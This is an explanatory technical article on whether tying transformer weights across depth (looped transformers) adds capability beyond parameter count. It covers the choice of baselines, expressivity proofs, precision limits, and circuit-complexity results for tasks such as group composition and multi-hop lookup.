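# Does tying weights across depth add capability beyond parameter count?

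## What is weight tying across depth, and what counts as a fair comparison?

Weight tying across depth means using the same parameters at several depths of a neural network, instead of separate ones for each layer. This adds computing steps without adding parameters, and the question is whether those steps let the network do anything that an untied network with the same number of parameters could not. Published results conflict, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experimenters held equal.

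### Layers and loops

A neural network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network holds a list of d numbers for each token, where d is the width. A layer takes in all the lists and returns revised ones of the same length. It first applies attention, which updates each token's list with information from other tokens' lists, and then a small feed-forward network that works on each list separately. Depth is the number of layers the input passes through in a row. Each layer can only use what earlier layers have produced, so depth limits how many calculation steps can build on one another.

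A layer's parameter count depends on its width, d. Attention needs four d × d matrices, which hold 4d² parameters. The feed-forward network expands each list from d to 4d entries and shrinks it back, which takes another 8d². The total is 12d² per layer. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) uses this figure, which leaves out the table that turns tokens into lists. Doubling the depth doubles this count, and doubling the width quadruples it.

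A looped transformer takes a group of layers, the block, and applies it several times before it gives its output. (Some papers use "block" for a single layer. Here it is whatever group of layers the network repeats.) Write $h_t$ for the state after loop t, meaning the lists for all tokens at that point. Then

$$h_{t+1} = F_\theta(h_t)$$

where F is the block and θ its weights, the same θ in every loop. An untied network of the same depth would have a separate θ for each step. Many designs also add the input again at each loop, so the update becomes $h_{t+1} = F_\theta(h_t, e)$, with e the original token lists. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, treat this as an option that they switch on and off. Schwethelm and colleagues found that it helped, at a cost of 2d² extra parameters.

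In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) write k⊗L for a block of k layers looped L times, so k⊗1 is an ordinary k-layer model. A k⊗L model has an effective depth of kL but only k layers of unique parameters. A 2⊗2 model with layers A and B runs them in the order A, B, A, B. In *Looped Transformers*, a survey of the field, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) point out that the order A, A, B, B would use the same weights and depth but compute something else.

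Many looped models repeat only their middle layers. A few untied layers, the prelude, run once before the loop, and a few more, the coda, run once after it. Inkling 2 Mini, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, has 24 distinct layers: 6 run once, the next 12 run three times, and the last 6 run once. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model architectures, counts 48 layer applications per token. The prelude and coda limit how much storage tying can save. Schwethelm and colleagues compare models with an effective depth of 20, including two prelude and two coda layers. Looping the middle eight times cuts the total parameters by a factor of about three rather than eight, from 98.3 million to 30.3 million.

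### Three baselines

Suppose a 4⊗6 model has width 1024. It runs 24 layers but stores only 4, each with 12 × 1024² ≈ 12.6 million parameters, for a total of about 50 million. Three untied models are obvious comparisons.

| Model | Stored layers | Width | Unique parameters | Effective depth | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped 4⊗6 | 4 | 1024 | 50 million | 24 | 604 million |
| Equal-parameter shallow baseline | 4 | 1024 | 50 million | 4 | 101 million |
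| Equal-depth baseline | 24 | 1024 | 302 million | 24 | 604 million |
| Fully matched baseline | 24 | 418 | 50 million | 24 | 101 million |

FLOPs are arithmetic operations, the usual measure of compute. The last column gives the FLOPs for one forward pass, using the common convention of counting two each time the network applies a weight.

The equal-parameter shallow baseline, often called "iso-param", is the same four layers run once. Comparing against it tests whether repetition helps when storage is the only constraint. This is the easiest comparison for a looped model to win, because the looped model also has six times the depth and compute.

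The equal-depth baseline, often called "iso-FLOP", has 24 separate layers of the same width. It tests how much capability tying loses when depth and compute are the same. This comparison puts the looped model at a disadvantage because it has fewer parameters, and the gap grows with the loop count. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), a 4⊗8 model has 3.22 million parameters, while its 32-layer counterpart has 25.72 million. In *Looped Actor* (2026), which trains agents on planning puzzles with up to 16 loops, the looped model has 0.5 million and the baseline about 8 million.

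These two baselines regularly lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. *CHASE* (2026) tested looped language models whose effective depth matched that of an untied 24-layer model. The looped models had better perplexity (a measure of next-word prediction error, where lower is better) than untied models with the same number of stored layers, but worse perplexity than the 24-layer model.

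The fully matched baseline is an untied model with the same parameter count and effective depth as the looped model, so its layers must be narrower. Setting 24 × 12w² equal to 4 × 12 × 1024² gives w = 1024/√6 ≈ 418, and in general the width shrinks by a factor of the square root of the loop count. This comparison tests whether a fixed number of parameters works better in a few wide layers run many times or in many narrow layers run once. Of the three comparisons, it comes closest to testing whether tying adds something beyond parameter count and depth.

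One weakness of matching an untied network to a looped model in both depth and parameter count is that the untied network has to be narrow, and narrow, deep networks may simply perform badly. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) made an untied transformer deeper and narrower while keeping its parameter count roughly fixed. Validation loss, the error of next-word prediction on unseen text, was lowest at 24 layers. At 64 layers it was 0.076 higher for a model with 374 million parameters and 0.035 higher for one with 778 million. A looped model may therefore beat a 64-layer untied network because that network is so narrow.

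Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* They trained small models to memorise synthetic biographies, looping an 11-layer block of width 192 four or eight times, and compared them with all three kinds of untied model. The narrowed versions had widths of 96 and 66. At the end of the forward pass, the untied models of equal depth held about as much readable information as the looped ones, except for the 88-layer narrow model on the largest set of biographies.

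The other weakness is in the last column of the table. An untied network uses each weight once per token, so its compute is proportional to its parameters. A 4⊗6 model uses each weight six times, so an ordinary untied model cannot match it on both parameters and compute, and the "fully matched" baseline does a sixth of the arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model can get around this because it stores many alternative sub-networks but runs only a few of them for any given token, so its compute is not proportional to its parameters. *SMELT* (2026) uses such models to match looped and untied networks on FLOPs, parameters and cache at the same time. The cache is the memory a language model keeps of the tokens it has already processed. Looping tends to enlarge it because each pass through a layer can need its own entry.

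The looped models in *Inside the Loop* also have a signal for the current iteration, which the untied models lack, and a different weight initialisation, so tying is not the only difference between them. Two models trained on the same number of tokens may have used different amounts of compute, so matching training tokens does not guarantee matching compute, or vice versa.

### Three meanings of "capability"

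Even once the baseline is chosen, "can do more" might refer to what the network could compute in principle, what it learns to compute in training, or how well the trained model scores for its size or the compute it uses.

Expressivity is the set of functions an architecture can compute for some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. The equal-depth baseline is always at least as expressive as the looped model, because copying the block of a trained 4⊗6 model six times into an untied 24-layer network gives the same function. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) builds such an untied network, and with all copies set equal it exactly reproduces the looped model's loss and outputs. Tying weights at a fixed width and depth therefore can't add functions, so if a looped model beats its equal-depth baseline, the cause must lie in training.

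Neither a tied model nor the shallow baseline with the same number of parameters is guaranteed to compute everything the other can. A 4⊗6 model can take more steps than a 4⊗1 model, but it may not be able to compute everything the 4⊗1 model can, because its block must act on its own output five more times without spoiling the result.

Training may not find a solution that an architecture can represent. Any architecture, together with its training method, has an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others. Zhang and colleagues point to parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A transformer of fixed depth can compute parity, but training has trouble finding a solution that still works on longer strings. For looped models, theorists have constructed weights that carry out many kinds of iterative algorithm. Proofs that training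 arrives at such weights are much scarcer, and the ones that Le and colleagues review cover simplified attention mechanisms under special assumptions about the data. A proof that suitable weights exist is therefore weak evidence about a trained model, and a trained model's failure does not show that the architecture was incapable.

The last sense, the score a model reaches per parameter or per FLOP, is the one most developers care about. *Truncate or Not?* compares a two-loop model with an untied twin that has about 1.5 times the parameters. At equal width, and so nearly equal compute, the looped model's loss was higher by 0.013 on average. Widening the looped model until it had about 80% of the twin's parameters made its loss lower than the twin's by 0.005 to 0.017 in all twelve pairs of runs, but it then used 15 to 22% more compute per token. The looped model did better per parameter but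 worse at equal compute, so a developer limited by a phone's memory and one paying for training by the hour could reasonably draw different conclusions from these runs.

### Origins

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) brought the idea to transformers in *Universal Transformers*. They applied one layer repeatedly and borrowed a halting mechanism from earlier work on recurrent networks, so that each token could stop after a different number of steps. They noted that with a fixed number of steps, their network is a multi-layer transformer with tied parameters. The Universal Transformer scored 28.9 on an English–German translation benchmark, against 28.0 for a standard transformer with the same number of parameters. This comparison holds parameters equal but not computation, and the tied model used more computation because it repeated its layer.

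Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) tied weights to save memory in *ALBERT*. They shared one set of weights across all 12 layers of BERT, a widely used language model of the time. This cut the parameters from 89 million to 12 million and lowered the average benchmark score from 81.6 to 80.1. Almost all of the loss came from sharing the feed-forward networks; sharing only the attention weights did not lower the score. They then trained a tied model four times as wide as BERT-large. It scored 88.7 with 235 million parameters, while BERT-large scored 85.2 with 334 million, but it processed training data about three times more slowly. ALBERT also changed the token table and the training objective, so tying does not account for all of the gain.

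In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) observed that the state of a tied network tends to settle towards a fixed point, a state that the block maps back to itself. They modelled infinitely many loops by solving for that point directly with a root-finding method. On a standard text corpus, a small untied model with 4 layers reached a perplexity of 35.8, a tied model with 16 layers and slightly fewer parameters reached 34.9, and the equilibrium version reached 32.4.

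Bai and colleagues also proved that a tied network can reproduce any plain deep network at the same depth if it receives the input at every layer and is as wide as all the original layers combined. Each original layer has its own slot in the wide state, and each pass computes the next slot. This construction saves no parameters, because the tied matrix contains all the original weights, with zeros elsewhere.

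Later implementations often dropped the halting mechanism and kept only the shared layers. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes a revival in 2025 and 2026, when several separate lines of research returned to running one shared block repeatedly. By then, developers were releasing looped language models of practical size, such as Huginn and Ouro, and others were converting pretrained untied models into looped ones called Recursive Transformers.

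The question matters in 2026 because some models that people use now loop their layers. Raschka's gallery includes Nanbeige 4.2, which runs its whole 22-layer stack twice, and GLM-5.4, which runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, for a total of 106 layer applications. The extra passes use compute on every token, in both training and inference, and that compute could have gone into an untied model.

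## With the number of parameters fixed, what can repetition compute?

An untied network can use the same weights in every block, so a tied network of the same width and depth can't compute any function that an untied one can't. Repetition can therefore add expressivity only over untied networks that have the same number of parameters but less depth.

Tying can also remove functions that a model could otherwise compute. The smallest possible block, g(x) = ax, has one weight. Two untied copies compute a₁a₂x, which can have any slope, but applying one copy twice computes a²x, whose slope is never negative.

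### How much depth tying can cost

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, studied this cost on in-context linear regression. The network receives example inputs and outputs that follow an unknown linear rule, and it must predict the output for a new input. The scale of the inputs differs between problems, and κ is the ratio of the largest scale to the smallest. (Formally, κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue that the inputs' covariance matrix may have.)

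In a simplified transformer with linear attention, each layer can perform one step of gradient descent on the problem. If the inputs have the same scale s in every direction, layer t multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a_t s, where a_t is a step size set by that layer's weights. An untied network can use a different step size in each layer, but a looped network has a single step size a, so its error after L loops is proportional to (1 − as)^L. Suppose s can be anywhere from 1 to κ. The error must not grow at s = κ, so a can be at most 2/κ, and each loop then removes at most a fraction 2/κ of the error at s = 1. The number of loops needed to reach a given error therefore grows in proportion to κ.

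An untied network can choose its step sizes from a Chebyshev polynomial, so that the number of layers it needs is proportional to √κ. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that no transformer of this simplified kind can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For κ = 100, cutting the error to 1% takes 27 untied layers or 231 loops of a tied layer.

This gap depends on the limits of the simplified layer. If the attention layers can use all their weights, a looped transformer with eight extra attention layers can run Newton's method, which needs only about ln κ loops. This matches the lower bound on depth for untied transformers in the same setting, so tying adds almost no depth there.

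### Seven parameters in a loop

For a gain at equal parameters, consider the tent map, f(x) = 2·min(x, 1−x). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. A small network can compute it with two ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$$

This network has seven parameters: two input weights, two thresholds, two output weights and an output bias, which is 0 here.

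Looping applies f to its own output. As x goes from 0 to ½, f(x) rises from 0 to 1, so f(f(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, f(x) falls back to 0 and f(f(x)) traces a second tent. Each further loop doubles the number of tents, so after L loops the graph is a zigzag of 2^L straight pieces.

An untied ReLU network with one input and N hidden units computes a piecewise linear function with at most 2^N pieces, however the units are arranged in layers. Each unit is either on or off at a given input x, so there are 2^N possible on/off patterns. For a fixed pattern, every unit's input and the network's output are linear functions of x. Requiring a unit to be on (or off) then restricts x to one side of a threshold, and all these requirements together leave at most one interval. Each pattern therefore gives at most one piece.

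Every hidden unit needs at least one weight, so seven parameters allow at most seven hidden units and 128 pieces. The looped tent has 256 pieces after eight loops.

The untied network can't closely approximate the zigzag either. The eight-loop zigzag alternates between 0 and 1 at 257 evenly spaced points. If a network's output differed from the zigzag by less than ½ at all of these points, it would have to cross ½ at least 256 times. Each straight piece crosses ½ at most once, so the untied network's 128 pieces are too few.

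The same argument works for any number of parameters. An untied network with P parameters has at most 2^P pieces, and the tent block exceeds that after P + 1 loops while still storing seven numbers. This proves that a looped network can compute functions that no untied network with the same number of parameters can.

Looping saves only a modest number of parameters, though, roughly in proportion to the loop count. An untied network needs at least L hidden units to make 2^L pieces, and L copies of the tent block make them with 7L parameters.

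Tying saves many more parameters if the untied network also has to be shallow. After m loops, the tent network's output at k/2^m is 1 if k is odd and 0 if k is even, so it can tell whether any whole number below 2^m is odd or even. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that an untied network with W parameters and L layers can do this only if m is at most a constant times L·log(W/L). If L stays fixed, W has to grow exponentially with m.

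### One block for every continuous function

The tent map is a single convenient example. Zhang, Lu and Zhao (2023), in *On Enhancing Expressive Power via Compositions of Single Fixed-Size ReLU Network*, proved a result that covers all continuous functions of d inputs between 0 and 1. For any such function f and any whole number r, there is a block g for which

$$\left\| \mathcal{L}_2 \circ g^{\circ(3r+1)} \circ \mathcal{L}_1 - f \right\|_{L^p} \le 6\sqrt{d}\;\omega_f\!\left(r^{-1/d}\right)$$

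Here g runs 3r + 1 times. The linear maps L₁ and L₂ carry the input into the looped state and the answer out of it, much like a prelude and a coda. The block g is a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 69d + 48, whatever f and r are. ω_f(t) is the most that f can change between two points at most t apart. The left side is a kind of average error, so the error can still be large on a tiny part of the input range. A second theorem bounds the error at every point, but it needs a much wider block.

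With one input, the block and its two linear maps have about 58,000 parameters. If f is never steeper than 1, the error is at most 6/r. Setting r = 600, which takes 1,801 loops, therefore keeps the error within 0.01, and 18,001 loops of a block of the same size keep it within 0.001.

In the proof, Zhang, Lu and Zhao divide the input range into a grid of small cells. One small block, applied repeatedly, finds which cell contains the input. A second block turns the cell's index into the approximate value of f in that cell. Finally, they merge the two into a single block that does both jobs, one after the other.

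The looped construction needs more depth than an untied network to reach the same error. On functions of d inputs with slope at most 1, an untied network of constant width and depth proportional to r can reach an error of order r^(−2/d), while the looped construction with r loops reaches r^(−1/d). An error of ε therefore takes about ε^(−d/2) untied layers or about ε^(−d) loops, which is the square of the untied count. Zhang, Lu and Zhao call the looped network's error "slightly worse", which seems too mild if compute matters. Leaving constants aside, an error of 0.01 with one input takes 10 untied layers or 100 loops. However, the theorem covers only one construction, and a better tied construction may exist.

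They also trained small looped networks to fit a wavy function of two variables, running a single-layer block one to four times.

| Block width | Parameters | Test error, 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,501 | 0.0122 | 0.000202 | 0.0000346 | 0.0000127 |
| 200 | 41,001 | 0.00892 | 0.0000460 | 0.00000351 | 0.00000111 |

Looping the narrow network four times cut its error by a factor of about 960. The looped network also did far better than the wide network run once, with a quarter of the parameters. The equal-parameter baseline, the narrow network run once, has just one hidden layer, so the measured gain from looping includes everything that depth provides. Zhang, Lu and Zhao warn that more loops may stop helping because deeper networks are harder to train.

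### Finite precision caps the number of functions

A block of fixed size can approximate every continuous function f as closely as one likes because the theorem allows its weights to be exact real numbers. All the information about f is in the digits of the weights, which can have as many digits as f requires.

If a computer stores each weight in b bits, a network with P weights has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. At a given loop count, each setting computes one function, so the network can compute at most 2^(bP) functions, whether or not its weights are tied. If a developer can also choose among M loop counts, the limit becomes M·2^(bP), which is like adding log₂M bits to the whole network.

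For example, if the one-weight block g(x) = ax has a three-bit weight that can take the whole values from −4 to 3, it can have eight slopes when run once. When it runs twice, its possible slopes are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. Looping adds three slopes (4, 9 and 16) and removes six (2, 3 and all the negative ones). In general, looping changes which functions a network can reach, but it can't raise the limit on how many.

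Precision limits the tent map as well. Each loop removes one binary digit from x, so an x with b digits after the point reaches 0 after at most b + 1 loops. If a machine keeps 20 such digits, the looped tent map returns 0 for every input from loop 21 on.

Counting also gives a minimum size for a network that can approximate every function with slope at most 1. If each of d inputs ranges from 0 to 1, the input space divides into (1/s)^d cells of side s. A function can have a bump of height s/2 in each cell, pointing either up or down, which gives 2^((1/s)^d) different functions. Any two of them differ by s at the centre of some cell, so a network whose error is below s/2 everywhere can match only one of them. The weights must therefore hold at least (1/s)^d bits in total. With ten inputs and s = 0.1, which corresponds to an error of 0.05, this is 10 billion bits, or about 312 million 32-bit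 weights, however many times the network reuses them.

This limit most directly affects how many facts a language model can store. The 4⊗6 model of width 1024 from the earlier comparison has about 50 million weights, which hold about 800 million bits at 16 bits each. Its equal-depth baseline holds 4.8 billion bits. A lookup table with arbitrary yes/no entries needs one bit per entry, so the looped model can't store an arbitrary table with a billion entries, no matter how many times it loops.

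### Weights with unlimited digits

Much of the theory of neural networks treats weights as exact real numbers, and there the counting limit doesn't apply. The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number m for which the network can produce all 2^m yes/no labellings of some set of m inputs by varying its weights. With P weights of b bits each, the VC dimension is at most bP, because 2^m labellings require 2^m different functions and the weights can specify at most 2^(bP). With real weights, it can grow with depth while the number of parameters stays the same.

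For untied ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, Bartlett and colleagues showed that the largest possible VC dimension lies between c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W, where c and C are constants. The lower bound relies on bit extraction. To store a table of yes/no answers, the network encodes each row as the binary digits of a single weight. The first layer selects the weight for the requested row, and the later layers strip off its digits until they reach the requested column.

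In one version of this construction, a network with 503 layers and 13,202 parameters can store any table of bits with 10,000 rows and 100 columns. But 10,000 of its weights need 100 binary digits each, so those weights hold a million bits, as many as the table.

An untied network also needs more parameters to add depth. Bartlett and colleagues cite an earlier bound by Goldberg and Jerrum that limits its VC dimension to order W², however the layers are arranged. A looped network can exceed this bound because stripping off a digit is the same operation every time, so it can reuse the same weights.

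Koiran and Sontag (1996), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this operation in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of an input sequence. Their proof uses the update

$$x \leftarrow 2x - y, \qquad y \leftarrow H(4x - 2y - 1)$$

where H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, and both updates use the old values of x and y. If x starts at half the stored weight and y at 0, then y gives the weight's binary digits one at a time, while x keeps whatever is left. Five weights are enough for this, however many digits there are.

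For piecewise-polynomial units, which include ReLU, Koiran and Sontag found that a recurrent network with w weights running for k steps has a VC dimension between about wk and w²k. Once k is much larger than w, this exceeds the w² limit on an untied network with the same number of parameters. They got their upper bounds by unrolling the network and ignoring that the steps share weights, so they were surprised that their lower bounds did not look "much different".

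A recurrent network receives a new input element at each step, while a looped transformer has the whole input from the start. In Koiran and Sontag's proof, the time when a non-zero element arrives determines which digit the network outputs. A looped network could instead receive the digit's position as a number and count down by one per loop, so the argument applies to it too.

These gains depend on the extra digits and mostly disappear on real hardware. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2023), in *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning*, compared recurrent sigmoid networks with and without a little random noise in each neuron's output. Without noise, the number of training examples a learner needs to get close to the best such network grows at least in proportion to wT, where T is the number of steps. With noise of size σ, it is at most about w·log(T/σ), ignoring smaller logarithmic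 factors.

The noise can be smaller than the computer's rounding error, in which case it makes no practical difference to the network. For σ = 2^(−32), log₂(T/σ) is about 42 for a thousand steps and 52 for a million, so a thousand times more steps add about as much capacity as ten more bits per weight would.

Koiran and Sontag's results for networks whose units output only 0 or 1 are consistent with this. The state of such a network with n units is only n bits, so it cannot store a long string of digits. If the inputs are also 0 or 1, their upper bound on the network's VC dimension is of order wn + w·log w, regardless of the number of steps.

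*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) treats precision as one of the resources that determine what a network can compute. The results it surveys assume a fixed number of layers and compare transformers with classes of Boolean circuits. That comparison changes if the number of loops can grow with the input.

### What it takes to replace an untied network

Looping saves the most parameters on functions that a short program can compute by repeating the same steps many times. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives an extreme example, a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The network's first layer grows with the input, and after it a five-layer block runs repeatedly on small patches of the state. Simulating a longer run takes more loops but no more shared parameters.

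For transformers, Saunshi and colleagues proved a more general result. Take an untied transformer that runs L layers, of which only R are distinct, with H attention heads per layer. A single layer looped L times can compute exactly the same function if it has

- R·H attention heads,
- R times as many hidden units in its feed-forward network, plus a number of order L,
- a width of d + R + 2 instead of d.

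The proof assumes that the values inside the original network are bounded.

The large layer contains all R original layers side by side. The extra entries in the state hold a loop counter and R switches, and on each loop the counter sets the switches so that only one original layer is active. To turn off a feed-forward network, the construction subtracts a large number from the input of each unit, so that ReLU returns 0. To turn off an attention head, it makes the head attend only to a dummy token with an all-zero list of numbers at the start of the text, so the head adds nothing.

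At 12d² parameters per layer, the R distinct layers have 12Rd² parameters in total. The large looped layer that contains them has about 12Rd(d + R + 2), plus a small number for the counter and switches, so it is always slightly larger. It saves parameters only compared with an untied network that stores all L layers separately, and only if some of those layers are copies of one another. It also uses about R times as much compute, because every loop runs all R layers and discards the results of all but one.

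Applying this to the models of width 1024 gives the following, leaving out the counter and switches:

| Original model | Distinct layers | Parameters, original | Parameters, one looped layer | FLOPs per token, original | FLOPs per token, one looped layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⊗6 | 4 | 50 million | 51 million | 604 million | 2.4 billion |
| 24 untied layers | 24 | 302 million | 310 million | 604 million | 14.9 billion |

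In the first row, the looped layer saves no parameters over the 4⊗6 model, which already stores each of its layers once. It uses a sixth as many parameters as a 24-layer network that stores six separate copies of the same four layers. In the second row, all the layers differ, and the conversion adds 8 million parameters and takes about 25 times the compute. Saunshi and colleagues apply the theorem to a task that requires following a chain of references through a string of letters. An existing untied solution reuses a few distinct layers, so a single looped layer with at most three heads can replace it.

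Bai and colleagues' wide tied network has a separate slot for each original layer. For L layers of width d, its tied matrix has L²d² entries. Only about Ld² of them are non-zero, but a computer that stores the whole matrix needs L times as much memory as it would for the original network. Saunshi and colleagues' construction avoids this by using switches, so that all the layers take turns using the same d entries of the state. Neither construction can compress a network whose layers are all different. The counting limit rules this out for any general method, because a tied replacement needs at least as many bits as the original if every setting of the original's weights computes a different function.

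## What changes when the number of loops grows with the input?

A looped model can run more loops on a longer input without storing any new weights. An untied network has a fixed number of layers, so it has to fit all its calculation steps into them however long the input is. This difference matters for problems in which the number of steps that build on one another grows with the input. Researchers identify these problems by comparing transformers with circuits.

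### Why fixed depth is a limit

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that takes in n bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the circuit takes given enough hardware.

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Complexity classes group problems by the kind of family that can solve them. In all the classes below, circuit size grows at most polynomially with n (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ).

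| Class | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs per gate | constant |
| TC⁰ | the same, plus threshold gates | constant |
| NC¹ | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs per gate | proportional to log n |
| AC^d and TC^d | as for AC⁰ and TC⁰ | proportional to (log n)^d |

A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. A threshold circuit can compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of ones, by checking in parallel whether it has exactly one, exactly three, exactly five and so on. This takes the same few levels of gates for any string length n. AC⁰ circuits provably can't compute parity.

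Without further conditions, a family of circuits can compute functions that no algorithm can, because nothing connects the circuit for one input length to the circuit for the next. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that numbers all computer programs and has the nth circuit ignore its input and output 1 if the nth program eventually stops. Each circuit is trivial, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops. A uniformity condition rules this out by requiring one simple procedure to generate the whole family. For example, a family is L-uniform if a program with only about log n bits of working memory can write out the circuit for length n. A similar question arises for transformers, since some theorems allow different weights for each input length and others use one set of weights for all lengths.

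Kolaitis and Sengupta explain why fixed-depth transformers belong in TC⁰. An attention layer averages up to n values for each token. Threshold gates can do this in a constant number of levels if the values have about log n bits. The feed-forward network works on one token at a time, so its circuit depth doesn't grow with n either. If one layer takes c levels of gates, 24 layers take 24c levels, regardless of input length. If the number of bits per value doesn't grow with n, fixed-depth transformers are limited to AC⁰.

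TC⁰ is contained in NC¹, and most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) lists composition in certain groups among the problems that may separate the two.

### Composing group elements

A group is a set of operations that can be done in sequence and that each have an inverse, such as the rearrangements of five objects. Composing n operations means finding the single operation with the same effect as doing all n in order.

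For some groups, a constant-depth threshold circuit can compose a long sequence of elements by counting. The result of many quarter turns, for example, depends only on how many there were in each direction. More generally, composition in a solvable group breaks down into a fixed number of counting stages. The smallest group that is not solvable is A₅, which consists of 60 of the 120 rearrangements of five objects. Composing its elements is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so constant-depth threshold circuits can do it only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class.

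With more depth, composition is easy in any group. The order of the elements matters, but the grouping does not, so a network can combine neighbours in pairs. Eight elements take three loops:

| After loop | Results so far |
|---|---|
| 0 | g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄, g₅, g₆, g₇, g₈ |
| 1 | g₁g₂, g₃g₄, g₅g₆, g₇g₈ |
| 2 | g₁g₂g₃g₄, g₅g₆g₇g₈ |
| 3 | g₁g₂g₃g₄g₅g₆g₇g₈ |

Every loop repeats the same step, finding the neighbouring result and composing it with the current one. A thousand elements take ten loops and a million take twenty.

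Saunshi and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can do this in ⌈log₂ n⌉ loops, for any finite group. An earlier construction with the same depth used different attention weights in each layer. In the looped version, if the group has |G| elements, the feed-forward network has |G|² hidden units plus a few more, enough for one unit per entry of the group's multiplication table. The width is 3(⌈log₂|G|⌉ + ⌈log₂ n + 1⌉). For A₅ this gives:

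| Elements | Loops | Width | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 30 | 3,636 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 51 | 3,636 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 81 | 3,636 |

The width grows with log n because telling n positions apart takes log₂ n bits, and the construction uses constant precision, so each entry in a token's list holds only a few bits. The parameter count therefore grows slowly with n. The feed-forward matrices hold about 220,000 parameters for eight elements and 590,000 for a million, and each length needs its own set of weights.

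A network could use less depth by composing more than two elements at a time, but a lookup table for the compositions would grow quickly. Composing four elements of A₅ at once halves the number of steps but increases the table from 3,600 entries to 60⁴, or about 13 million.

### One set of weights for every length

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed the dependence on n from the weights. They studied regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise in one pass from left to right. Examples include the set of strings with an odd number of ones and the set of sequences of A₅ elements whose composition leaves everything in place. Each symbol changes the machine's state in a fixed way, and these changes can be composed in pairs, like group elements.

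One transformer loops an eight-layer block ⌈log₂ n⌉ times on a string of length n, then runs nine more layers. The same weights work for strings of any length, as long as the precision grows in proportion to log n.

Tying complicates the construction in two ways. First, different tokens take part at each level of the pairing. An untied network can have this pattern built into each layer's weights, but a looped block has to compute it from each token's position, which requires integer division. Second, each layer adds its output to the state, so the block must reset its temporary values to zero before the next loop so they don't interfere with it.

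An untied network avoids the division and needs only 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers:

| Longest input | Looped: stored layers | Looped: effective depth | Untied: layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 17 | 57 | 29 |
| 1,024 | 17 | 89 | 45 |
| 1,048,576 | 17 | 169 | 85 |

If all layers are the same size, then at a million tokens the looped model stores a fifth as many parameters as the untied one and uses twice the compute. With only 17 layers, the untied construction handles strings of at most eight tokens, though a better construction might handle longer strings with the same number of untied layers.

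By the same formula, an untied 32-layer network can recognise any regular language on strings of up to 64 tokens, and an 80-layer one can do so up to 262,144 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, which omit the formula's rounding up. When they trained untied transformers to compose A₅ elements, each doubling of the input length took about 4.8 more layers.

### Following chains by doubling

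Looped models can also follow long chains of references in few steps. In p-hop induction, the network starts at the last letter of a string. On each hop, it finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter just after it. The task is to give the letter reached after p hops.

Take the string a b a c b a c a, with p = 4. The last letter is an a at position 8. The previous a is at position 6, so the first hop leads to position 7. The next three hops lead to positions 5, 3 and 2, so the answer is b.

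Going one hop at a time would take a number of steps proportional to p. Instead, the positions can work in parallel and double the distance each round. In the first round, every position looks up its one-hop destination, so position 8 holds a 7 and position 7 holds a 5. In the second, each position copies what its destination holds, so position 8 gets the 5, which is two hops away. Position 5 now holds a 2, its own two-hop destination, so when position 8 copies that in the third round, it has made four hops.

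To handle p hops, the single looped layer that Saunshi and colleagues constructed for this task needs ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 loops, which is 4 loops for 4 hops and 7 for 32. Its width is constant, and its precision grows with log n. Its depth matches the known lower bound for untied transformers, so tying weights requires essentially no extra depth on this task.

Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer decides whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. After each loop, it has recorded which pairs of points are connected by a path within a certain number of steps, and this limit doubles from one loop to the next (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). To double the limit, the transformer checks every triple of points i, k and j. If i reaches k and k reaches j within the current limit, then i reaches j within twice that limit. The model has 17 initial layers, a two-layer block that it loops ⌈log₂ n⌉ times,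 and one final layer.

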